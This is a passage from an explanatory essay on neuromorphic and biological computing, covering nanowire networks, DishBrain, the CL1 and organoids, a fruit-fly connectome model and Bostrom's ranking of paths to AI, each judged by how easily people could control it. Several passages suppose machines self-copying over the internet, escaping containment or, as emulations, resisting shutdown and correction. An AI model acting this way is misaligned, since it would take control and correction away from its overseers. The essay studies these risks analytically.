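The drone's Loihi chip is not mortal, because it is digital and its weights will run on any other Loihi chip. A nanowire network would be mortal if it stored its learning in the junctions. Even today's version is partly mortal, because the 39,200 weights from one device would be of little use on another whose wires are arranged differently.

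Copies of a digital model can also pool what they learn. Suppose three copies each have one weight at 0.50, and training on different data would change it by +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04. The average change is +0.02, so every copy sets the weight to 0.52 and benefits from all the data. Nanowire networks cannot do this, because a junction in one network has no counterpart in another.

This comparison persuaded Hinton that digital systems were the greater danger. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) writes that thousands of identical digital agents can look at thousands of different datasets and share the results, which is why a chatbot can learn thousands of times more than any one person. Digital systems can also use backpropagation, the standard way to work out how much each weight contributed to an error, and he knows of no method for analogue hardware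 that scales as well. He concluded that large digital systems probably learn far better than brains do and may soon be far more intelligent than people. The magazine Noema presents this reasoning as why he changed his mind about AI.

Hinton's argument is about how much a system can learn, not whether it would have a goal that conflicts with human control. But people can copy digital models exactly, which lets the models share knowledge and would also let them spread.

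Some researchers think mortal machines will be more important than Hinton expects. *Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that building a general intelligence may require at least considering mortal computation. If so, the most capable machines might be ones that nobody could copy or read. So far the evidence favours Hinton, since every leading AI system is digital.

### How far mortality would limit a machine

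To get rid of a mortal machine, someone has to destroy only one object and doesn't need to understand how it works. That is an advantage over software. Stopping a nanowire network is also easy if someone can reach its power supply.

Correcting it would be harder. Engineers can save a digital model before changing it and go back to the saved version if the change fails. They could not save the state of thousands of junctions that they cannot measure, so a failed correction might be permanent. After an accident, investigators could not run a copy to find out what went wrong, and if the device had burned, everything it had learned would be lost.

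Mortality prevents exact copying, but Hinton notes that an older analogue machine can still pass on its knowledge if a younger one learns to imitate its outputs. He calls education "a slow and painful process", though how slow depends on how much there is to teach. A second digit reader could learn from the first one's answers in perhaps two hours, if imitation worked about as well as learning from the correct labels. Digital models already learn from one another this way, as SpikingBrain2.0 did from a stronger model. A machine taught this way could pick up its teacher's mistakes along with its skills.

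Teaching requires a second device, many examples and time, which give people a chance to notice. But a mortal machine that had an internet connection and could write software might more easily write an ordinary digital program to pursue the same goal, and that program could spread. Containing such a machine would then depend on what it could access, whatever it was made of.

Better simulation would weaken the protection too. An accurate simulation of a particular device would let safety researchers examine it without risk, but it would also be a digital copy that anyone with the file could run. Engineers could hardly learn to read such a machine fully without also learning to copy it.

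Finally, an irreplaceable machine may be hard to give up. A factory might spend a year training a controller. If the controller is digital, the managers can switch it off for repairs and restore it from a backup. If it can't be backed up and starts to behave oddly, wiping or replacing it means losing the year's work, so the managers may delay doing so even though the off switch still works.

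## Living neurons that control a machine

The junctions in a nanowire network behave only roughly like synapses. Some researchers use real synapses instead. They grow living nerve cells on a grid of electrodes that picks up the cells' pulses and sends pulses back, and they connect the grid to a robot or a computer game. The cells change their connections over time, which might make such a machine hard to control, but the machines built so far can do very little, and their cells die without constant care.

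### Robots steered by rat neurons

Novellino, D'Angelo and colleagues (2007), in *Connecting Neurons to a Mobile Robot*, linked neurons from rat embryos to a robot. Signals from the robot stimulated the cells, and the cells' firing steered the robot.

A machine controlled by living neurons doesn't have to learn anything. *An Overview of In Vitro Biological Neural Networks for Robot Intelligence* describes a robot that Warwick and colleagues built to avoid obstacles. They first found two electrodes in their neuron culture where a pulse into one reliably triggered activity at the other. When the robot met an obstacle, it sent a pulse to the input electrode, and activity at the output electrode made it turn. The cells relayed a signal, which a wire could also have done. The review also describes an experiment in which DeMarse and colleagues used a culture to keep a simulated aircraft level.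 They stimulated the cells through one electrode for pitch and another for roll, and software turned changes in the cells' response into corrections.

Later, Tessadori, Bisio and colleagues (2012), in *Modular Neuronal Assemblies Embodied in a Closed-Loop Environment*, kept rat cells alive for three to eight weeks and used them to steer a virtual robot around obstacles in a circular arena. In *A Novel Robot System Integrating Biological and Mechanical Intelligence*, rat neurons controlled a real robot that had to find objects using a camera. The robot made no correct turns before the neurons were trained and some afterwards, an improvement the researchers call preliminary.

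### How DishBrain played Pong

The best-known experiment came from Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system in which a culture of 800,000 to a million cells played a simplified version of Pong. The player moves a paddle up and down to keep a ball from getting past it. Some cultures came from mouse embryos, and the team grew others from human stem cells.

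Eight electrodes carried information about the ball. Its position relative to the paddle determined which electrode was active, and its distance determined how fast the pulses came:

pulses per second = 4 + 36x

Here x is 0 when the ball is at the far wall and 1 when it reaches the paddle's side, so a ball halfway across produced 22 pulses a second.

Every 10 milliseconds, software counted the cells' own pulses in two parts of the chip. More activity in one part moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down. Few cultures fire equally in both parts, so the software scaled the counts toward a common target. Without this scaling, the paddle tended to rush to one side.

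When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes sent the same regular burst for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the electrodes sent stronger pulses at random places and times for four seconds. After a pause, the ball set off again in a random direction.

This feedback comes from the free energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who was a co-author. According to the theory, living systems act so as to make their sensations less surprising. Surprise has a mathematical definition:

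surprise = −log₂(probability)

A pulse that is equally likely to come from any of eight electrodes carries 3 bits of surprise, while a fully predictable pulse carries none. Since a miss brings unpredictable pulses, a culture should shift toward activity that prevents misses, even without a reward.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. The cells' activity became more disordered after random pulses, as the team had predicted. But it became at least as disordered when the team replaced the random pulses with silence, and those cultures played worse. Kagan and colleagues call their results supportive but not conclusive. They also mention a simpler explanation, in which regular pulses stabilise the synapses that produced a hit and random pulses disrupt those that produced a miss.

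On either account, the cells don't need any concept of winning at Pong, and any other way of avoiding the noise would work equally well. If engineers gave a robot's culture random pulses whenever the robot hit a wall, the culture could avoid the noise just as well by keeping the robot still as by learning to steer. Living cells can therefore learn the wrong goal in much the same way as the agent that ran to the coin's old position.

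### How much the cells improved

The team ran 399 sessions of 20 minutes, including controls with chips that held nutrient fluid but no cells, cultures that moved the paddle without receiving any information about the ball, and a computer simulation in which random noise moved the paddle. Only the mouse and human cultures that received the full signals had longer rallies in the last 15 minutes than in the first five. Their rallies in those last 15 minutes were also longer than those of all the controls.

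The improvement was real but modest. A rally counted as long if it had more than three hits. The average gain was 10.4 times its standard error for human cells and 6.2 times for mouse cells. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but these ratios don't measure how well the cells played. If the gains followed a bell curve, the ratios imply that about one human-cell session in five, and more than one mouse-cell session in four, showed no improvement. The 138 human-cell sessions came from only 11 cultures, so they are weaker evidence than 138 independent tests would be.

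In the first five minutes, the human cells did worse than chips with no cells on them, so part of their gain was catching up. By the end, their rallies were longer on average than those of every control, but they had significantly more long rallies only when compared with the random-noise simulation.

A second set of 486 sessions tested the feedback. Cultures improved over time only with the full feedback. Cultures that got silence instead of pulses did less well, but better than those whose ball bounced on after a miss. Information about the ball was therefore not enough without some consequence for missing it.

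During development, the electrodes sometimes picked up the team's own stimulation and the system counted it as cell activity, so even an empty chip could seem to play. The team fixed this by ignoring the motor readings whenever the system sent a pulse, and the empty chips in the final experiment are good evidence that the fix worked. However, the experimenters knew which condition they were running and did not assign conditions at random.

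Kagan and colleagues also found no robust learning from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to start over with each session.

### The dispute over "sentience"

The paper's title says that the neurons "exhibit sentience", and its abstract uses the term "synthetic biological intelligence". Thirty neuroscientists signed *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), which challenged the claim that a single layer of cells had shown intelligent and sentient behaviour. According to Fierce Biotech's *Neuron, meet silicon*, they argued that such language could change what the public regards as sentient and start ethical debates based on a misunderstanding. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre in 2022, a scientist had already described the results as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit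 responses".

Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, denying that they had wanted publicity and saying they had meant "sentience" in a modest, technical sense. Their original paper defines it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They pointed out that researchers have identified at least 71 definitions of intelligence, and that their usage fits many of them. They agreed with their critics that the terms matter, and proposed that papers include glossaries until the field settles on standard definitions.

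This definition of "sentient" is clear enough, but much broader than most readers would expect. A drone that adjusted its weights in response to camera input would arguably be sentient too. Most people take the word to mean that something can feel, and the Pong experiment did not test for feeling. Whether a machine can feel also doesn't settle whether people can control it. A culture of neurons that suffered could still be easy to switch off, and Wiener's missile computer could start a war without feeling anything.

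### A computer with neurons inside

In 2025 Cortical Labs began selling the CL1, a computer that uses living neurons. It costs about $35,000, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026). Each unit holds around 200,000 human neurons, about as many as a small bee has, and keeps them alive for about six months. Customers can also run programs on the cells over the internet.

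The company has connected these units into racks. Twenty units have been running at the National University of Singapore's medical school since August 2026, and a site in Melbourne has 120, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026). The partners hope living cells can do some of AI's work with a fraction of the electricity, but no published benchmark supports this. iDNES.cz's *Firma staví datacentra z živých lidských mozkových buněk. Teoreticky mají spoustu výhod* reports that Singapore could eventually have up to 1,000 units. A thousand units would contain 200 million neurons, but in separate cultures that could communicate only through software.

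The most famous demonstration of the CL1 is a company video from February 2026 in which neurons play the shooting game Doom. The character found enemies and fired at them, but it was clumsy and died often, according to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*. Popular Science's *Computer run on human brain cells learned to play ‘Doom’* reports that an independent developer with little experience of biological computing built the connection to the game in about a week. His software turned the picture on the screen into electrical pulses that the cells could respond to. The video cannot show how much of the play came from the cells rather than the software.

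There is better evidence of learning in a simpler task. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, a paper from Cortical Labs and a Honda research institute, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) had cultures move through a simulated grid by following a signal that, like a smell, grew stronger toward its source. The hard part was choosing how to translate the signal into pulses. The team tried about 1,300 combinations of settings over 4,000 hours, and 12 of them (fewer than 1%) produced consistent learning.

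With those 12 settings, the cells did better than conventional neural networks that learned the same task by trial and error with the same amount of practice. This supports the company's claim that neurons can learn from little experience. The advantage is narrow, though, because a conventional network in a simulation can usually practice as much as it needs. The 4,000 hours of searching for good settings also took experience, even if no single culture had all of it.

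Other researchers have begun to treat the CL1 as a reservoir, much as Zhu and colleagues treated their nanowires. Sasitharan Balasubramaniam's laboratory at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln found in a September preprint that the cells keep a short-term trace of earlier inputs, according to Yeni Akit's *Bilim insanları peşine düştü... İnsanların yerini yapay zeka alacak! Beyin hücreleri*. The laboratory also trained a system to play the racing game Mario Kart, which it says took minutes with reservoir computing instead of days.

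In unpublished work, the same team reports that the system could still play Mario Kart after training on other tasks. That would be a notable change from DishBrain, which forgot what it had learned, but the skill may be stored in the trained readout rather than in the cells. A saved readout would keep working as long as the cells responded to the game in the same way.

### Brain organoids

DishBrain's cells lay in a single layer, whereas an organoid is a small three-dimensional cluster of tissue that researchers grow from stem cells. A brain organoid contains neurons that organise themselves and fire, and at a month old it may be a millimetre wide. Organoids that grow for more than nine months develop some features that brain cells normally have only after birth, according to Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026).

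Journalists often call organoids mini-brains, which annoys many of the researchers who grow them. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who works with these researchers, told Undark that organoids are too small to be brains and, more importantly, have the wrong architecture. They resemble only parts of a brain.

At the University of California, Santa Cruz, Ash Robbins and colleagues trained organoids grown from mouse cells to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart. The task is like balancing a ruler upright on an open palm, and engineers often use it to test control systems. When a run of attempts went worse than the recent average, an algorithm chose which neurons to stimulate with a rapid burst of pulses. Jacobs reports in *Lab-grown brain tissue successfully solves a classic AI training problem* that organoids given this targeted stimulation balanced the pole proficiently in 46% of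 test cycles, more than ten times the rate for organoids that received random pulses or none. After about 45 minutes without activity, the trained organoids performed no better than they had at the start.

The team published this work in *Cell Reports*. It is stronger evidence than the Doom video, because the organoids that got random pulses show that stimulation alone does not produce the skill. But ordinary software trained the cells by keeping score and deciding which neurons to stimulate. Keith Hengen, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis who was not involved in the work, stressed in Technology Networks' *Brain Organoids Can Be Trained To Solve a Goal-Directed Task* that the tissue had no body, no senses and "no goals to pursue".

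Human organoids have since identified Braille letters with high accuracy, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *Computers Made of Human Brain Tissue Identify Braille Letters In Breakthrough*. This is useful progress for the field, though a cheap conventional chip could do the same. David Haussler, who co-led the pole-balancing study, says his group wants to understand the brain and treat its diseases, and has no plan to replace computers with tissue.

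### Whether people could control such a machine

Nobody can predict in detail what a new culture will do. Two cultures from the same cells grow different connections, most of which nobody can measure. DishBrain's chip recorded from 1,024 electrodes at a time, about one for every thousand cells. Some cultures fired so unevenly that they never did better than the controls. The search through 1,300 settings is also a sign that engineers lack a good theory of these networks, since with one they would not have needed to try so many.

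The range of possible actions is much easier to predict. DishBrain's cells could only move the paddle up or down, however strangely they fired. Cells that control a robot can likewise produce only the movements that its software allows.

That software is also the best place to correct the machine. Every pulse has to pass through this ordinary program before it moves anything, so engineers can put a speed limit or an emergency stop there, like the self-driving car's directly connected brake pedal. They can't edit a synapse in living tissue as they can edit a weight on Loihi. They can train the cells again, but if the organoids are typical, the correction may be lost within an hour. They can also start a new culture, which took about 80 days for some of DishBrain's human cells and 10 for its mouse cells.

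These machines are very easy to stop. DishBrain's cells lived in an incubator at 36°C, and someone had to replace half their fluid every two days. They could tolerate at most an hour and a half of testing at a time. A culture that became uncontrollable would die if operators stopped maintaining it, and they could disconnect the electrodes if they did not want to kill it.

That choice would matter to someone who suspected that the cells could suffer and hesitated to kill them. As long as disconnecting the culture stops the machine, nobody has to decide between the culture's welfare and human control of the machine.

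A culture cannot spread by itself either, and Kagan and colleagues found no sign of dividing cells when they checked their human cultures. Talavera and Ulmann (2025), in *Brain Organoid Computing*, list short lifespan and poor reproducibility among the field's challenges, which make the technology harder to commercialize but also lessen the worry about escape.

Remote access complicates this a little. On its *Cortical Cloud* page, Cortical Labs says that cultures in its online service can exchange data with outside sensors in real time, and it suggests uses from customer service to security. Cells in Melbourne could then steer a machine on another continent. The people next to the machine could not reach the dish, so they would need a switch on the machine itself. The same is true of any robot controlled from a distant data centre.

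Neuron cultures that lived for years and kept what they learned would pose the same problems as any irreplaceable machine that keeps learning. But they would still depend on incubators to survive and on a program to carry out their commands.

### Rules about consent and suffering

Most of the ethical discussion of organoid computing concerns the tissue and the people it came from. Researchers have written a lot about whether organoids might become conscious, which matters because a conscious organoid might suffer. *Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of DishBrain, is largely about sentience and mixing living and artificial intelligence.

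A 2026 article in *Nature* argues that consent is the more immediate problem, according to Exame's *Células cerebrais humanas podem virar computadores* (2026). Many donors gave cells for medical research and signed broad consent forms that allow future studies. Someone who wanted to help cancer patients may not have imagined that a company would use the cells in a computer. The article compares this to the case of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe whose members gave blood for diabetes research in the 1990s. They later learned that scientists had also used it to study mental illness and the tribe's ancestry, and the dispute went to court.

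Qazinform's *Lab-grown brain computers spark new ethical debate* describes a proposal under which researchers would preferably create new cell lines from donors who agree specifically to biocomputing. If that isn't possible, they would ask earlier donors for fresh consent, though the proposal acknowledges that some donors of older samples will be impossible to find. As a last resort, an independent ethics committee would decide whether to allow the use of existing cells. The proposal also calls for dedicated committees to oversee biocomputing projects.

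These proposals barely address loss of control. Their priorities are sensible for tissue that struggles to play Pong, since the donors are real people now and an escaped culture is not a realistic danger. But the same committees could easily also ask what machine the cells will control and who can disconnect it.

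## The simulated fruit fly brain and Bostrom's warning about partial copies

Researchers can copy a map of a brain's connections and run it as a program, which they can't do with neurons in a dish. They have done this for the fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000 neurons. The program reproduces a few things that a fly's brain does, although nobody fully understands how that brain works. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that it would be dangerous to build a machine as intelligent as a person this way, without fully understanding how the brain it imitates works.

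### From one fly to a wiring diagram

To map a brain's connections, researchers need images sharp enough to show every branch and synapse. Nearly all existing maps come from electron microscopes. Zheng, Lauritzen and colleagues photographed a whole fly brain this way for *A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster* (2018). They soaked the brain in heavy metals to make the cell membranes visible, set it in resin and cut it with a diamond knife into 7,062 slices. Each slice was about 40 nanometres thick, roughly a two-thousandth of the width of a human hair. They photographed all but 12 of the slices, producing about 21 million images that took up 106 terabytes.

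Each image shows neurons only in cross-section, so following one neuron through the brain requires matching its outline in each slice with its outline in the next. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, used software to do most of this. Scientists and volunteers then corrected the software's mistakes, and other programs located the synapses. The wiring diagram, or connectome, has 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. It also includes an estimate of which chemical each neuron releases, since some chemicals excite the next neuron and others inhibit it.

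The diagram describes one female fly. Its strong connections largely agree with those in an earlier map of part of another fly's brain, so it is a reasonable guide to flies in general. But the main neurons of the mushroom body, which flies need to learn and remember smells, vary a lot between individuals. That variation matters for copying a particular animal instead of a typical one.

### Turning the diagram into a program

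Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built their model from an earlier version of the diagram, with 127,400 neurons. Most of the neurons missing from that version were light-sensing cells, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*. The model treats every neuron as a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, like those on many neuromorphic chips:

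dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀))/T

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds, and g is the signal from other neurons. When an excitatory neuron fires, it raises g by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse it makes onto the receiving neuron, and an inhibitory neuron lowers g by the same amount per synapse. The signal then fades within a few milliseconds. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts, 7 millivolts above rest.

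With these numbers, about 162 excitatory synapses have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire, because g decays before the voltage can fully respond to it. Fewer are enough if the pulses repeat.

Shiu and colleagues tuned only one number, the 0.275, to fit the model's behaviour. They set it so that strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons made one feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. The model's other numbers came from the wiring diagram or from earlier work on flies. Other researchers have instead trained networks with a fly's wiring to perform a task, and one such model had 734 adjustable numbers.

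The model simplifies the brain in many ways. It ignores the shapes of neurons and treats each one as purely excitatory or purely inhibitory. It leaves out direct electrical junctions between cells, which the images don't show, and the slower chemical signals that change how whole circuits respond. Every neuron stays silent until something stimulates it. The connections never change, so the model cannot learn, and it has no states such as hunger or tiredness. One simulated second took about five minutes on a single processor thread, so the model ran about 300 times slower than a fly.

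### How often the model was right

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. The motor neuron MN9 lifts the largest part of it. When Shiu and colleagues stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the response depends on the fly's actual wiring and not just on the size of the network.

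They also activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, in the model and in live flies genetically altered so that light would switch those neurons on. The model predicted that 11 types would lift the proboscis, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect, four lifted the proboscis.

That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, but answering "no effect" every time would have got 92. More impressively, the model found 10 of the 14 types that did have an effect, with only one false alarm. Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91% agreed with experiments, or 84% without the 106 easy ones.

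One of the model's predictions contradicted earlier work, which had suggested that a little-understood group of taste neurons attracts flies to weak salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding unless the sugar signal was strong. Tests on live flies confirmed both parts of the prediction.

The model's errors are also informative. Activating a type of neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but it had no effect in the model. Phantom probably works by inhibiting a second neuron that normally suppresses the feeding circuit. In the model, that neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. The model also got a type called Usnea wrong, apparently because it uses one of the slow chemical signals that the model omits.

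The fly model is about as easy to control as Samuel's checkers program. Its connections are fixed, and anyone can stop it. People can download and copy it, but it can only calculate which simulated neurons fire. Researchers can also switch off any single neuron and run the same second again, which nobody could do with the junctions of a nanowire network. Shiu and colleagues switched off 200 neurons in turn to find out which ones the feeding response needs. They could not fully explain the circuit when they copied it, and experimenting on the copy helped them understand it.

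### A fly brain in a simulated body

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that walks, stops to clean its antennae and eats a piece of banana. Dots in the shape of a fly's brain flicker beside it. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly", according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong.

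Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a much more modest account. The team joined Shiu's model to NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints that other researchers had built from X-ray scans. Every 15 milliseconds, the program activates the sensory neurons that match events in the virtual world, so sugar on a leg activates the taste neurons there. It then runs the brain model, reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain, and sends the body simple instructions, such as "walk forward" or "turn left".

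Separate controllers, which had already learned to imitate walking flies, turn the brain model's instructions into leg movements. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this, but Eon's fly has none of them. The team chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. Eon describes the activity in the visual system as "somewhat decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

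The LessWrong essay argues that a short script could replace the whole brain model and produce much the same video. The script would make the fly groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. This criticism is fair as applied to the video but not to the original model, which Shiu and colleagues tested against live flies and shuffled wiring.

In *The digital sphinx*, Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington made a similar point by connecting a simulated fly body to the wiring diagram of a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons and no legs. An artificial neural network between the two learned by trial and error to turn the worm's neural activity into leg movements, and the simulated fly walked. Realistic walking is therefore poor evidence that the brain controlling it is realistic.

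Reviewers for the journal eLife pointed out that Brunton's team had not tested whether the fly would still walk with random or shuffled wiring in place of the worm's. A worm crawls by bending rhythmically, so its circuits may have supplied a useful rhythm. Eon may also have used a different method from Brunton's team. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon used the same kind of trial-and-error learning, but Eon's own account mentions only imitation and settings chosen by hand.

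Shiu told The Transmitter that the virtual fly is "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, argues that a better test would compare activity inside the model with recordings from a living brain. Even a perfect copy of the brain might not be enough to reproduce the fly's behaviour. A map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026, suggests that local circuits spread through the body control much of that behaviour, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*.

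### What is missing for a mouse or a person

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish simulation from emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original, while an emulation also produces them through the same internal processes, at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on a person's diary may imitate their style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the person's brain would find the memory or report that there wasn't one.

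Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu, call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. Shiu's fly model just qualifies, with about 91%. They grade it poorly on other features, such as whether connections can change and whether slow chemical signals are present. They report that no existing model of any animal scores well on every feature.

Larger simulations exist, but they rest on less data. In November 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japanese partners announced a simulation of an entire mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. It has about 26 billion synapses and 9 million neurons, about 70 times as many neurons as the fly model. Nobody has a wiring diagram of a mouse cortex, and the largest piece that researchers have mapped in full detail is one cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the mouse's brain. The builders of such a simulation therefore have to infer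 most of the connections from statistics, which makes it less of a copy than the fly model.

The gap is much wider for people. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Images of a whole human brain would fill at least 2 zettabytes, about 19 million times as much as images of the fly's brain. Mapping costs have fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fish's.

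Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a whole mouse brain needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which would fit on four to seven of the largest GPUs, although moving data between the chips would slow the model down.

Even with enough money and storage, a wiring diagram would not show how strongly each connection acts or how each cell responds. Researchers need recordings of living brains to find this out. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once, even in a worm with about 300. In mice the record is about a million neurons, around 1% of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent recordings of whole mammal brains for the foreseeable future. They therefore want to use small animals to learn how to work out a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, then apply the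 same rules to larger brains. Nobody can do this reliably yet, and nobody knows which biological details an emulation could safely leave out.

### Bostrom's ranking of paths

Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, compared several routes to human-level machine intelligence in a 2014 article for The Conversation. He wanted the people who built such a machine to know what they were doing, and ideally to be able to prove theorems about how it would behave as it became more intelligent.

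Bostrom preferred working from mathematical first principles to imitating the brain. A student who works out the answers in an exam probably understands them better than one who copies from a classmate, and a programmer who borrows a few of the brain's tricks is like the student who copies. Bostrom called the result "neuromorphic AI", meaning any program with elements taken from biology, whatever chip it runs on. He objected for the same reason to brute force, which uses enormous computing power in place of insight. Perhaps the most attractive route, in his view, was to make people wiser and more intelligent first, even though smarter people would build the machines sooner.

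The fly model supports Bostrom's premise. Its builders reproduced part of a fly's behaviour from the wiring and one adjustable number, without a theory of how the brain works. When the copy failed, as it did with Phantom and Usnea, they could compare it with living flies to look for the reason. Nobody could do this for a machine more intelligent than any person, because it would have no original.

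Whole brain emulation means running a detailed copy of a particular brain as a program. Bostrom thought this would take very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. In principle, a good enough copy would keep the person's beliefs, desires and personality. But he expected a cruder process to work first and produce "a distorted human-ish mind". He thought the research would probably contribute to neuromorphic AI even before that.

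A faithful emulation must get nearly everything about the brain right, but a partial copy can be useful with much less. To emulate a brain, researchers must learn how its cells process signals and how its connections change with experience. An AI company could use that knowledge long before anyone had scanned a whole human brain. If so, a donor who funded emulation research because emulations seemed safe might be speeding up the machines that Bostrom considered less safe.

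The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far. None of the leading AI systems of 2026 is built on a connectome. Emulation research is also a tiny field, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on its goals. They consider inferring what a circuit does from its structure an unsolved problem, so emulation may need more theory than Bostrom assumed. If so, people who make useful partial copies may have to understand more of what they are copying, which would weaken his objection.

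Some researchers want this spill-over to happen. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) propose making AI safer by copying selected features of the brain, such as the robustness of human perception and people's capacity to cooperate. They accept that copying everything would also reproduce human faults, and that some of this research could increase the risks. Their plan depends on telling helpful features from harmful ones and copying only the helpful ones, which Bostrom worried a copier would not know enough to do.

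### Whether an emulated person would be safe

Other researchers think a copy of a person would be the safest kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence across a wide variety of tasks. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, report that Daniel Eth argued in 2017 that whole brain emulation is likely the best path to safe AGI, especially if the people copied are particularly moral. Part of the appeal is that people have a lifetime's experience with human motives and none with those of an alien machine. A committee could also choose someone with a long record of honesty, and the copy would start with that person's values, so programmers wouldn't have to write them down.

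Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had already given reasons for doubt, which Everitt and colleagues summarise. An emulated brain would live in a different environment and have different abilities, so it might not stay as moral as the original. A person's record shows how they behaved with a body, a family, neighbours who could object and about as much power as anyone else. It is much weaker evidence of how they would act as a program that could think far faster than its supervisors. Bostrom has suggested that an AGI might think a million times faster than a person, which means it would do more than 2,700 years of human thinking in a day.

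Small errors in the copy could also matter. Mineault and colleagues discuss a suggestion to copy an exemplary person such as Gandhi. They point out that a replica could behave in unintended ways if some of its physical details were wrong or it received different inputs, and that even identical twins can lead very different lives.

Another problem with relying on an emulation's familiar motives is that they include the wish to stay alive. The theory that a machine would resist being switched off is speculative for most designs, but most people would certainly resist. An emulation might mind less if its operators only paused it and it trusted them to start it again. Its operators might also hesitate to delete it, since that could amount to killing someone.

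Correcting an emulation would be harder still. Engineers could restore an earlier saved version, but they could not remove one bad intention from billions of connections that they don't understand. They would have to persuade the emulation, as they would a person. An emulation would also be a file, so it could copy itself if it gained access to the internet and enough computers. Each copy would have the same values and blind spots. Eth's proposal therefore helps most with prediction, where it relies on knowledge of human character, and much less with the other three questions.

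On this reasoning, a partial copy is riskier than an exact one, because it might have a person's abilities without whatever restrains them. Everitt and colleagues note that a neuromorphic AGI could be less safe than an exact copy for this reason. They also report a reply from Jilk and colleagues, who argued in 2017 that brain-inspired designs were preferable to other kinds of AGI because people know a great deal about human drives, and so could anticipate the dangers of a machine that shared them and plan its training accordingly. Jilk and colleagues also doubted that anyone could prove much about any AGI. If they were right, Bostrom's mathematical path would lose its main advantage.

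### Success without understanding, by another route

The leading AI systems of 2026 are large language models, which were developed by training on enormous amounts of text with enormous computing power, not from brain scans or mathematical first principles. Of the paths Bostrom described, this is closest to brute force. His example was genetic algorithms, which resemble the method the Delft team used to evolve its drone's controller. Language models learn more efficiently, but computing power has still substituted for insight. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2018 that it is "infamously hard" to understand exactly what a deep neural network has learned. Researchers have made progress since then, but nobody can yet fully explain how a leading model reaches its answers, let alone prove how it will behave.

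Bostrom was therefore right that people could build very capable machines before they understood them. But they did so without closely imitating the brain, so this isn't evidence that imitation is especially dangerous. In 2014 he could compare neuromorphic AI with a mathematical approach whose builders would understand what they were making, but no one has built a capable general system that way. The realistic alternative to a partial copy of the brain is now a language model, which its builders don't fully understand either. Jilk's pessimism about proofs has held up well so far.

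A defender of Bostrom could answer that language models are themselves neuromorphic AI. Bostrom wrote that the brain is a neural network, learns through reinforcement and has a hierarchical structure, and he thought a few more such principles might be enough. Language models are layered neural networks, and developers usually refine them with reinforcement learning. On this reading, his forecast was remarkably good. But "neuromorphic" then covers nearly all of modern AI, and his ranking gives no particular reason to worry about connectomes or spiking chips.

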